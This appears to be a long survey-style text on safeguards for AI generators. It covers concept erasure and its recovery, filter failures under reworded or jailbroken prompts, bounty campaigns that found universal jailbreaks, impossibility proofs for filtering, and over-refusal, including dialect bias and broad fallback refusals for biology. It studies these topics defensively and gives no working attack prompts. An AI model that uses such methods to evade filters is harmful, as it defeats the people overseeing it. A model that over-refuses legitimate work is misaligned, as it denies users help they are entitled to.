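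Many newer methods try to erase more than a single word. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) replaces the keyword with a varied set of prompts, each verified to produce the concept reliably, and reports better results on tasks such as erasing ten celebrities at once. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses reference pictures as well as text. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) uses sparse-autoencoder features, which researchers have also used for probes.

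*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that retrains the linear modules that respond to a concept. It finds them by comparing each module's response to a prompt for the concept with its response to an empty prompt. The method works on both older and newer model designs, which is unusual. Of the 22 earlier methods the paper lists, only one had been tested on or adapted to Stable Diffusion 3, and only five to FLUX, another recent model.

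### What erasure removes and what it damages

Most papers on erasure test their own method with their own choice of prompts, measures and settings, so their figures are hard to compare. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Erasure or Erosion?* by testing 17 erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in the same way. They used 200 prompts that all produced nudity in the original model. To measure damage to related concepts, they rewrote each prompt without the nudity, for example from "a naked man" to "a man", and scored how well the pictures matched. They also tested composition, which includes counting, placing objects and giving each object the right colour. The table shows nine of the 17 versions.

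| Method | Nudity prompts made safe | Match to rewritten prompts | Composition score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | – | – | 17.87 |
| SPM | 59.0% | −2.9% | +0.4% | 18.04 |
| MACE | 89.5% | −36.6% | −16.6% | 18.82 |
| ESD | 93.0% | −9.2% | −10.5% | 17.96 |
| SAFREE | 93.0% | −12.1% | −7.8% | 18.19 |
| UCE | 93.5% | −1.8% | +1.2% | 18.24 |
| ACE | 99.5% | −14.7% | 0.0% | 18.34 |
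| ResAlign-u | 100% | −11.4% | −2.8% | 18.49 |
| ADV | 100% | −64.5% | −36.6% | 18.48 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −92.7% | −83.7% | 73.11 |

Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent tradeoff between removing nudity and keeping the model's other abilities. The most extreme methods fit this pattern. EraseDiff, for example, removed all nudity by nearly destroying the model. But MACE removed less nudity than UCE and did far more damage, so some methods are worse on both measures. ResAlign-u produced safe output for every prompt, with moderate losses in other abilities.

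FID is a poor guide to this damage because a model can produce attractive, realistic pictures that have little to do with the request. ADV and ResAlign-u have almost identical FIDs, but ADV lost more than five times as much of its ability to follow the rewritten prompts.

Nudity may be one of the easier concepts to isolate. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods of erasing everyday objects, using 5,056 prompts such as "a small red metallic chair". Erased objects still appeared in 23% to 34% of the pictures, down from 93% before erasure. Objects that the model should have kept appeared in only 53% to 67%, down from 92%, and those most similar to the erased object were affected most. In one example, erasing "blue couch" left all the models unable to draw a blue chair.

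Erasing a category did little to remove its members. After Saha and colleagues erased "vehicle", prompts for cars, buses and other vehicles still produced a vehicle 92% to 95% of the time, almost as often as before. Erasing the variants of an object one at a time worked better than erasing them all at once. But the developer then has to think of every variant, as with a keyword list.

Erasure also made models more likely to give one object's attributes to another. Given a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird, one model that had benches erased drew a wooden bird. This kind of error occurred in about 35% of the original model's pictures and in 52% to 61% after erasure.

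Characters and public figures raise a further problem because each one is a separate concept. Zhang and colleagues tested nine defences inside the model and counted a prompt as a failure if either of two pictures broke the rules. Stable Diffusion 1.4 without defences failed on 82.6% of copyright prompts and 91.4% of political ones. SPEED, an editing method, cut political failures to 20.1%, but its copyright failure rate was 85.4%. UCE cut political failures to 23.9% and copyright failures to 54.5%. TRCE, which fine-tunes the model to erase both the text and the visual side of a concept, had the lowest copyright failure rate, at 15.7%. A keyword list drawn from the same prompts stopped nearly all the logos and cartoon characters without changing the model, so a hosted service has little reason to erase such characters from it.

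Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model. Mansi and colleagues also built their library of twelve methods around it, and plan to support newer versions. Results on newer models are less complete. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports that the original FLUX.1 [dev] failed a nudity test on 1,554 of 4,000 pictures. Choosing the starting noise more carefully improved an existing erasure method, but some failures remained.

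### Deleted or only hidden

Gandikota and colleagues wrote in 2023 that users could not circumvent their erasure method, ESD, even if they had the model's weights. Researchers have since recovered erased concepts from models edited with many methods, including ESD. They now disagree about what the edits do to the model's knowledge.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways erasure can work. In avoidance, the model still has the knowledge needed to draw the concept, but the prompt no longer leads it to do so. In destruction, the model becomes unlikely to draw the concept whatever the input. The paper, co-written by two of ESD's inventors, Gandikota and David Bau, classes ESD as avoidance.

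The team erased ten kinds of object and three art styles, then tested the models with ordinary prompts and with several methods of recovering the concept. The table gives the results of the strongest recovery test overall.

| Method | Concept appears, ordinary prompts | Concept appears, recovery test | Unrelated concepts drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
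| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful with ordinary prompts, but they differ on the recovery test. The methods that resisted recovery best did the most harm to unrelated concepts. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at drawing the concept. The task-vector method first trains it to get better, then applies the opposite change to the original weights. Both seem to damage knowledge that other concepts share.

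Lu and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on recovery tests, which may put back information the model had lost instead of finding information it had kept. As they strengthened the edits, gradient ascent and the task-vector method tended to settle on one replacement for the erased concept, while ESD produced a wide variety of pictures, much as a model does without a meaningful prompt. They would expect this variety if ESD mainly breaks the link from the words to the concept.

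Methods don't always fit neatly into one of the two categories. STEREO resisted the recovery test in the table, but in another test the concept returned in 21.2% of pictures. This probably means that methods differ in how much knowledge they remove, and that passing one test doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

This weakens the argument from open weights but doesn't defeat it. A user can delete a filter by changing a few lines of code, while recovering an erased concept usually takes more skill and computation. But only one person has to recover the concept, because that person can share the restored model. An erased concept can also return by accident. Li and colleagues cite a study in which this happened after someone fine-tuned the model on unrelated data, and people who download image models often fine-tune them.

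The counterpart in language models is called unlearning. A developer might train a model to lose its knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous while keeping the rest of its knowledge of biology. Here too, a model that stops answering may still have the knowledge. A further difficulty, specific to language models, is that a capable one might work out a missing fact from others it still has.

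### What erasure can't replace

Erasure works best for something that a model should never draw for anyone and that looks much the same each time, such as nudity in a drawing app for children. Even there, Schramowski and colleagues recommend keeping a checker on the finished pictures.

Many rules depend on who is asking. A professional artist may need nude figures that would be unacceptable in a children's app. A provider can give artists and children different filters or Safe Latent Diffusion settings, but a model with nudity erased from its weights can't serve the artists, so the provider would have to run two models.

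Other rules depend on facts outside the picture, such as whether one of two people kissing is a real classmate. Erasing kissing would be far too broad, and the developer can't erase the classmate, who wasn't in the training data and appears only in a photo the user uploads. Erasing celebrities by name doesn't protect private people. *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that some recent methods use context to decide whether to suppress a concept. Such a method has to assess the request, as a prompt classifier does, and can make the same mistakes.

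The boundaries of a concept are also unclear. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also remove Edvard Munch's, and note that current methods don't offer that much control. Like a trained refusal, erasure produces no score to log and has no threshold to adjust. A provider that relied on it alone therefore couldn't move the boundary for disputed cases, and wouldn't notice if one user asked for the same forbidden picture 200 times.

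## Do safeguards hold when a harmful request is reworded?

How well a filter works on a reworded harmful request depends largely on whether it checks the prompt's words, the prompt's meaning or the finished output. Rewording tests a filter much as researchers tested concept erasure, which often looked complete until they tried to get the concept back by other means.

### One set of prompts, four image filters

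Zhang and colleagues tested four filters on the prompts in their benchmark, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate the images. Two of the filters, keyword lists the researchers drew from the benchmark itself and the text classifier NSFW-T, check the prompt. The other two, the LAION classifier and Q16, check the generated image. The researchers also tested all four together.

The table gives the failure rates, meaning the share of prompts for which at least one of two pictures was forbidden and got through.

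| Category | No filter | Keyword lists | NSFW-T | LAION | Q16 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 98% | 2% | 1% | 17% | 83% | 0% |
| Borderline pornography | 92% | 1% | 7% | 11% | 84% | 0% |
| Weapons and conflict | 85% | 22% | 11% | 82% | 37% | 18% |
| Bloody content | 68% | 12% | 26% | 67% | 18% | 11% |
| Terrifying content | 85% | 22% | 28% | 84% | 25% | 18% |
| Other disturbing content | 79% | 29% | 39% | 79% | 37% | 26% |
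| Drug crimes | 74% | 1% | 3% | 73% | 25% | 1% |
| Illegal trade | 53% | 2% | 24% | 49% | 47% | 1% |
| Theft and robbery | 73% | 5% | 9% | 68% | 26% | 1% |
| Other illegal content | 64% | 28% | 28% | 63% | 46% | 11% |
| Logos | 74% | 2% | 63% | 74% | 72% | 2% |
| Cartoon characters | 83% | 3% | 59% | 82% | 79% | 3% |
| Political figures | 91% | 18% | 31% | 91% | 76% | 18% |
| Political metaphor | 89% | 19% | 17% | 88% | 60% | 15% |
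| Average | 79% | 12% | 25% | 66% | 51% | 9% |

Of the two picture classifiers, the LAION classifier stopped most of the pornography and almost nothing else. Q16 let most of the pornography through but stopped about three-quarters of the bloody pictures. Neither stopped many pictures of logos or cartoon characters.

Some of these numbers can't be right. In the weapons row, the four filters together let through more than NSFW-T did alone, which is impossible if a flag from any one of them blocks the picture. The keyword column also looks too high in places. When Zhang and colleagues checked the same lists against the prompts alone, the lists caught 99.8% of those about political figures, so at most 0.2% should have failed, not 18%. The paper also gives an average of 17% for NSFW-T, but the filter's 14 results average 25%. Errors of this size can't explain the larger contrasts, such as 2% against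 63% for logos.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that risks are generally easier to identify in prompts than in pictures, but their test doesn't support a claim that general. A language model had edited most of the prompts to emphasise their category, which helps any filter that reads them, and the picture classifiers were applied to cases outside their training.

Results from the researchers' own picture grader suggest that pictures aren't inherently harder to classify. The grader, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, had an accuracy of 71.0% on the risky pictures when its instructions gave only a general definition of each category. Accuracy rose to 91.8% when the instructions described specific things to look for, such as a masked person with a weapon in a shop. A provider wouldn't know in advance which description to give a deployed filter, so it should expect accuracy below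 91.8%. Even with only the general definitions, the grader was more accurate than Q16 (47.9%) and the LAION classifier (17.1%) on the same task.

### The same requests in other words

Zhang and colleagues then took 700 prompts, 50 from each of the 14 categories, and rewrote them with five published methods for getting past filters. The next table shows how often a forbidden picture still got through, averaged over the categories.

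| Filter | Original prompts | Least effective rewriting | Average of the five | Most effective rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword lists | 2% | 10% | 31% | 64% |
| NSFW-T | 19% | 23% | 34% | 52% |
| LAION | 67% | 71% | 75% | 79% |
| Q16 | 47% | 53% | 56% | 58% |
| All four | 0% | 3% | 9% | 25% |

The keyword lists were the best single filter on the original prompts, but the most effective rewriting got past them nearly two-thirds of the time. Their entries had come from those original prompts, which gave them an advantage they lost when the wording changed.

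The rewriting method that most weakened the lists raised their failure rate to 64%, but raised NSFW-T's only from 19% to 23%. A rewritten prompt must keep enough of its meaning for the generator to draw the forbidden content, and a classifier trained on meaning can detect some of what remains. But another method raised NSFW-T's failure rate to 52%, so the classifier still misses some ways of expressing the same idea.

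The lists did slightly better than the classifier on average across the five methods. This average is of limited use to a provider because an attacker who can try all five will keep the one that works. NSFW-T was ahead by 12 points in the worst case.

Rewording weakened the picture classifiers the least, because it affects them only by changing the picture. Their failure rates still rose by up to 12 points, probably because the new prompts produced somewhat different pictures. They also had little protection to lose, since the LAION classifier already let through two-thirds of the original requests. A better picture classifier might block more of the original requests and still withstand rewording, but this test didn't include one.

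Using all four filters together was much safer than using any one. Even the most effective rewriting method got only a quarter of its requests past the combination, compared with 41% to 79% past a single filter. The combination might also block many more ordinary requests, but this benchmark can't measure that.

These results all come from a 2022 generator. Newer generators follow complicated prompts better, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why they also produce more forbidden pictures. With no filter, Stable Diffusion 3 produced forbidden pictures for 92% of the benchmark prompts, compared with 79% for version 1.4. Part of that gap arises because the researchers kept only prompts that had worked on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX. But HiDream, which was not used to select the prompts, produced forbidden pictures for 90% of them. Attackers have more wordings to try when a generator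 can follow more of them, and an old filter recognises no more wordings than before.

### Four rounds of attacks on a text system

For text, the most informative evidence comes from bounty programs. Cunningham and colleagues offered outside testers top payments of $25,000 to $35,000 for defeating successive versions of Anthropic's safeguards. The testers could change anything about a prompt, so these programs tested much more than rewording.

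Each tester received eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and looked for a universal jailbreak that would work on all of them. A language model wrote a marking scheme for each question, and an answer passed if it earned at least half as many marks as an unguarded model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it produced passing answers to more than five of the eight questions.

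The table shows their comparison of the four systems and the counts it is based on. "Compute" is the extra computation the safeguards use, scaled so that the first system equals 100.

| System | Model it protected | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Compute | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 100 | 0.073% |
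| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Four of the attacks on the first system worked on all eight questions, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours finding each one. The exchange classifier had one such attack, which took 100 hours to find. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for either of the last two systems. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

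Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the final system is the most robust of the four. Its discovery rate is 73% lower than the first system's, but it rests on a single find. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would be expected to turn up

198 × 0.01871 ≈ 3.7

vulnerabilities. If finds arrive at random at that rate, the probability of one or none is

e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12

A system no better than the first would do this well about 12% of the time, or about 15% after allowing for the uncertainty in the first system's rate, which is estimated from only 13 finds. The exchange classifier's result alone is even weaker evidence. It had two finds where the first system's rate predicts 4.2, and at that rate two or fewer would occur by chance about 21% of the time.

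The last three systems all read the response together with the prompt, and their pooled total was 8 finds in 993,000 queries. If they were as vulnerable as the first system, 8 or fewer of the 21 finds would fall in those three campaigns by chance between 4% and 5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the newer designs are harder to break than the old one, but very little evidence about which of the three is best.

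Even these calculations assume that every query was an independent try under the same conditions. But one skilled tester can account for several finds, and the conditions changed for the last two systems. Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions and let people practise on the old ones with the marking schemes, which should have made attacks easier to find. They also raised the rewards for attacks that worked on every question and cut them for attacks that worked on fewer, so a tester whose attack answered six had less reason to submit it. Queries also stopped using up testers' credits. If people then sent more casual queries, the number of finds per thousand would fall even if the system were no safer.

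The systems also protected different models, and a newer model may refuse more by itself. Sharma and colleagues had earlier found that the classifiers mattered most, so Cunningham and colleagues don't think the difference in models affects the comparison between the first two systems much. They don't separate the model's effect from the classifiers' effect for the final system.

Bounty hunters sent the two-stage cascade 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme later found some, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. A campaign that finds no universal jailbreak therefore shows only that its participants didn't find one with the tools and time they had. This also applies to the final system, which received about a third as many queries.

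### What the impossibility proofs establish

If every system so far could be bypassed somehow, perhaps every possible filter can be. Several groups have tried to prove this, using different assumptions about the filter and the attacker.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts with computer code. Suppose a model writes a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and erases the user's disk if it finds one. Determining whether the program is harmful would require settling Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no algorithm can answer every question of this kind about what programs do, so a filter for harmful program behaviour can't be right about every program.

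The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real systems, because real models produce outputs of limited length and real computers have limited memory. But predicting what a program will do can still be very hard, as makers of antivirus software know.

Their second result covers outputs of limited length. It has three assumptions:

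- The model can carry out any reversible transformation of its answer that a user asks for.
- A transformed answer is as forbidden as the original if the user can reverse the transformation.
- The filter sees only the output and doesn't know which transformations the user can reverse.

Under these assumptions, any permitted text might be a forbidden text in another form. The filter can't rule this out for any text, so a consistent policy has to allow everything or nothing.

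The conclusion is strong because it rests on strong assumptions. For any harmless text and any harmful one, some transformation connects them, but a user may be unable to specify it without already knowing the harmful text. Glukhov and colleagues accept that real attackers usually lack such knowledge. They also exclude filters that consider prompts and outputs together, and say this particular result would not hold for them. Anthropic's exchange classifier is a filter of that type. They do not analyse methods that read a model's internal states, though they expect guarantees to be hard to establish there too.

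In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) assume that the filter has much less computation available than the model it protects, which is closer to commercial practice. Large filters are expensive to run, and they add that a provider with a trustworthy filter as capable as the generator could use that filter as the generator.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can make quickly but that nobody can solve without a set amount of computation, even with many machines working at once. The standard example takes a number r, squares it t times and keeps only the remainder after division by n:

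r^(2^t) mod n

With r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77, a solver starts with 2, squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77, and gets 16. The puzzle's maker can take a shortcut because they know that 77 = 7 × 11. Dividing 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 leaves a remainder of 4, and 2⁴ is also 16. When n is the product of two very large primes, cryptographers believe that nobody without those primes can avoid the repeated squaring.

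Ball and colleagues prove that, given such puzzles, there are harmful prompts that fast filters can't detect. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, some language model will produce harmful outputs in response to a set of prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from the harmless ones. The model can do enough computation to work out what these prompts request, but the filter can't. Training the filter on more examples wouldn't help, because the two kinds of prompt look the same within its computational limits.

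In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the work, a "much faster" filter is usually one limited to t^ε steps when the model can take t steps, where ε is between 0 and 1. If the model can take a trillion steps, the result covers filters limited to a million steps when ε is 0.5, and filters with about a sixteenth of the model's computation when ε is 0.9. The proof therefore doesn't establish that a classifier one-tenth the size of its generator must fail.

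The researchers also designed the model in the proof to behave badly, and they concede in the 2025 version that its behaviour may be contrived. They answer that an outside body, such as a regulator, might need one filter that works on every model without access to the weights, and a single counterexample rules out that guarantee. A company that builds both the generator and the filter is in a better position, since it can examine the generator and train each to work with the other.

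The 2026 version adds a small experiment with two downloadable guard models, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma. Of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, Llama Guard missed 34% and ShieldGemma 79%. When the researchers disguised the prompts further in five ways, Llama Guard missed 66% to 88% and ShieldGemma 78% to 92%. These guards have only 8 billion and 2 billion parameters, and the researchers report no false positive rates. The experiment shows that small filters can lose most of their protection when the form of a request changes, but it is weaker evidence about a classifier that a provider keeps retraining against new attacks.

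A second theorem covers output filters, even those that use more computation than the generator. It assumes that the harm is hard to recognise, perhaps because it becomes apparent only when somebody acts on the answer. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. They say that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to judge from the output. The theorem therefore has little relevance to a nude picture and more to advice whose consequences take months to emerge.

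### Why a proof doesn't set the price of an attack

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the cryptographers' result as applying to any filter-based protection, including future ones. That is fair if "protection" means a guarantee. The proofs don't show that every filter is easy to get past, because they don't measure how often a filter fails or how long an attacker needs to find a failure.

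*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for a model that could produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether it breaks the policy. An algorithm can check for a fixed list of phrases, so a keyword filter can enforce a ban on them perfectly, although the list may poorly describe what the provider wants to stop. Where no such algorithm exists, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts.

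A filter can make infinitely many errors and still be wrong very rarely. A filter that makes exactly one mistake among all the texts of each length, measured in bits, makes infinitely many mistakes in total, but at a length of 100 bits it is wrong about only one text in 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly one in 10³⁰. For this reason, Amer and colleagues state that their theorem puts no lower limit on the average error rate. But an attacker will look for the mistakes rather than choose texts at random, and only testing can show how hard they are to find.

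Limiting the length of outputs removes the mathematical obstacle, because a provider could in principle list every possible response of up to 500 tokens and mark each as allowed or forbidden. In practice, the list would be too long to make, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁰⁰ responses of exactly 500 tokens.

Amer and colleagues recommend that rules for AI systems specify a tolerated error rate and the kinds of use and attacker it applies to. No inspection of outputs can ensure compliance with a rule that a system must "never" produce something defined by its meaning or effects.

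NIST, the US government's standards institute, drew a similar practical lesson in June 2026 from a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev. Vassilev extends Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof does not show how to find the prompts that work. He aims to make finding a new exploit take more resources than attackers have, through constant testing, frequent updates and plans for limiting the damage when an attack succeeds.

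By that standard, Anthropic's test result is more informative than any of the theorems. Testers needed a combined 1,736 hours to find one high-risk vulnerability in the final system, or about 43 forty-hour weeks for one person. That much work would put off a casual user, but not necessarily a well-funded group. The time needed could also fall quickly as automated tools improve, and once someone shares a working attack, others can use it with almost no work. A provider can make the system harder to break again by finding the attack and retraining, so a test result from one month may not describe the same service a few months later.

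### What an evasive answer is worth

People who build these defences also answer the impossibility results by arguing that getting past a filter tends to make the answer worse. The attacker has to ask in a way the filter doesn't recognise, and the model then has to answer a difficult question under those constraints.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how much a model's accuracy fell under two attacks of the kinds that had defeated their first system. They applied each attack to harmless questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and let Claude Opus 4 reason before answering. Its accuracy was 74.2% without an attack, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the second attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing.

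These losses compound when someone needs many correct answers. If a project depended on eight answers, each independently correct with the probabilities above, all eight would be correct 9% of the time with normal questions, 0.3% under the milder attack and about 0.01% under the harsher one. Making a weapon differs from taking a multiple-choice test, though, and an expert could catch and correct some of the errors.

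Cunningham and colleagues don't treat the loss as a dependable defence. The gap between 49% and 32.3% worries them because it suggests that attackers can find methods that degrade the model less. The successful attacks in their bounty programme preserved much of the model's ability, since every answer that counted earned at least half the marks of an unguarded one. Also, if a future model knows the subject much better than Claude Opus 4 does, an attack that reduces its accuracy by a third could still leave it more useful than Opus 4 was without any interference.

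The reply is also much weaker for images. One wrong temperature may make a set of instructions useless, but a filter should still block a picture of a mutilated body that has the wrong number of fingers.

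## What false positives cost and who bears them

Lowering a classifier's threshold makes it harder to evade but causes more false alarms. Most published figures are averages over all traffic, so it is hard to tell from them how much harm those false alarms do.

### What a flag rate of 0.05% can hide

The final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested would have refused 0.05% of live traffic, or 500 exchanges in a million. Suppose, for illustration, that one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, or 10 in a million. Even if the system caught all 10, the other 490 refusals, or 98% of the total, would be mistakes.

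The false positive rate in this example is 490 ÷ 999,990, or 0.049%, which is close to the flag rate only because harmful exchanges are so rare. If one exchange in 2,000 were harmful, as might happen while automated accounts were attacking a service, the million exchanges would contain 500 harmful ones. A flag rate of 0.05% could then come from a perfect safeguard that stopped only those 500, or from a useless one that missed them all and stopped 500 harmless exchanges.

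An average false positive rate can also obscure large differences between groups of users. In the earlier example, if 1,000 of the million exchanges come from toxicologists, vaccine researchers and other people whose ordinary work resembles misuse, and 400 of the 490 mistakes fall on them, the system wrongly refuses 40% of their requests. It wrongly refuses only about one in 11,000 requests from everyone else, who may never notice the safeguard.

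The unit of counting matters too. An AI agent on a long coding job might make 1,000 calls to the model. If each call had an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one interruption would be

1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

In practice, false alarms tend to cluster on certain topics, so they would interrupt fewer jobs than this, but would interrupt those jobs repeatedly.

### Benchmarks made of harmless requests

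Researchers measure over-refusal directly with collections of hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that sound dangerous. XSTest, an early benchmark for language models, has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench has tens of thousands of prompts, which a language model helped to write. OVERT, a counterpart for image generators, pairs hard negatives with a smaller set of dangerous prompts. A benchmark needs both kinds because a model that never refused anything would get a perfect score on the harmless prompts.

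These benchmarks are good for comparing two models, or two versions of one. They don't measure how many real users a service turns away, because they use prompts chosen for being likely to cause mistakes. They also usually contain only one wording of each request, so they can't be used to check whether people who word the same request differently get the same treatment.

### The same request in another dialect

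In August 2026, Kim and colleagues published an audit that tested this for image generators. They took 2,216 prompts for forbidden pictures from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark and adapted 2,400 harmless ones from photo captions, all in Standard American English. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, rewrote each prompt in five other varieties of English, which gave 23,080 pairs of prompts asking for the same picture. As a check, a different model translated the new prompts back into standard English, and automatic scores for toxicity and meaning barely differed from those of the originals.

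The researchers ran all the prompts through three text filters: NSFW-T, Latent Guard and the Moderation API, a classifier that OpenAI offers to developers. The table shows the share of prompts each filter flagged.

| Variety of English | NSFW-T, harmless | NSFW-T, harmful | Latent Guard, harmless | Latent Guard, harmful | OpenAI, harmless | OpenAI, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 71.6% | 3.8% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 30.0% |
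| African American | 32.4% | 88.1% | 8.1% | 52.4% | 0.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 76.1% | 2.8% | 45.2% | 0.2% | 28.2% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 74.1% | 8.6% | 41.9% | 0.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 69.4% | 1.3% | 34.6% | 0.2% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 73.2% | 6.5% | 41.7% | 0.2% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T had the widest gaps. For African American English, its flag rates on harmless and harmful prompts both rose by about 16 points, much like the effect of a lower threshold for those speakers. For Chicano English, false alarms rose by 28 points and correct detections by less than 5, so the filter was much worse at telling harmless prompts from harmful ones. The score for one harmless prompt, about a boy in midair on a skateboard, rose from 0.05 in standard English to 0.92 in the African American English version, above the threshold of 0.5. Harmless prompts in Jamaican English,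 however, set off about half as many false alarms as those in standard English.

Latent Guard's false alarms more than doubled for African American and Singaporean English. Kim and colleagues describe it as over-flagging harmful prompts in dialect, but that is weaker evidence of unfairness because catching more harmful prompts isn't a mistake.

OpenAI's classifier raised almost no false alarms in any variety, but it missed more harmful prompts in dialect. The same thing happened in a smaller test of two other languages. Its detection rate fell from 31.9% in standard German to 24.1% in Bavarian, and from 27.7% in standard Arabic to 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. (The rates are low even for standard English, probably because the benchmark includes logos, cartoon characters and public figures, which OpenAI's moderation categories don't cover.)

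A filter might wrongly flag any unusual text, whatever the dialect. To test this, the researchers added random typos to the standard prompts until an image model's text encoder placed them as far from the originals as it placed the dialect versions. Typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a point, so unfamiliar spelling can't explain its gaps of 17 and 28 points. Typos matched to African American English raised Latent Guard's false positive rate by 3.1 points, compared with 4.3 points for the dialect versions, so most of that increase may have little to do with dialect.

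The image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, didn't show the same bias. Two classifiers scored its unguarded pictures for harmful content, and no dialect moved the average score by more than 1.9 points out of 100. But PromptGuard, a safeguard that adds a trained string of safety embeddings to every prompt, did introduce bias into the pictures. Kim and colleagues counted a picture as over-censored if the safeguard made it match the standard-English request much less closely. PromptGuard over-censored 20% of harmless pictures for standard English and 40% to 50% for the five dialects, while Safe Latent Diffusion stayed below 1% for all of them. The measure is coarse, because a change of style or layout can also reduce the match. Still, a person who gets the wrong picture may not know that a safeguard caused it.

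Adding a small amount of dialect text to NSFW-T's training data may reduce its dialect gap. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier of the same design on standard English alone, and its false positive rate in dialect differed from its rate in standard English by an average of 11.5 points. When dialect versions made up 1% of the training data, the gap shrank to about 0.1 points. However, these classifiers were more than 99.9% accurate overall, which suggests that the test was too easy. All the harmful prompts came from one benchmark and all the harmless ones from photo captions, so a classifier could do well by recognising the source. A real service would probably need more than 1% dialect data.

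No native speakers wrote or checked the dialect prompts either. GPT-5.4 may have exaggerated some features, as when it added "and stuff" to the skateboarding prompt, so the gaps could be quite different in size for real users' prompts.

### Launching with a wide safety margin

The mistakes in the dialect audit were accidental, but Anthropic deliberately accepted many false positives when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026.

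A few approved partners could use the same model with fewer safeguards under the name Claude Mythos 5. In its launch post, Anthropic described classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Flagged requests went to the older Opus 4.8 instead, and the user received a notice.

Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but the company was no longer sure that this was enough. In one test, its new models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a viral shell used in gene therapy. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus. Fable 5 therefore passed most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Anthropic wrote that it had prioritised a quick, safe release, even if the safeguards were too broad.

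It also reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. That probably matched a programmer's experience, but a biologist would have had a fallback in almost every session.

Other users lost privacy when Anthropic began keeping all business traffic on the new models for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks and partly to find and reduce false positives.

The company later called its approach a "safety margin". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that its engineers deliberately set classifiers to stop some requests that they know are probably harmless, and that Fable 5's margin was much larger than at any previous launch. A little arithmetic shows why a company might do this. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, M the expected cost of answering a harmful one, and F the cost of stopping a harmless one. Stopping the request is the cheaper choice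 when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If wrongly stopping a harmless request costs the user $1 of lost time and missing a harmful one costs $1 million on average, the provider should stop any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. Nearly all the requests it stops near that threshold will be harmless.

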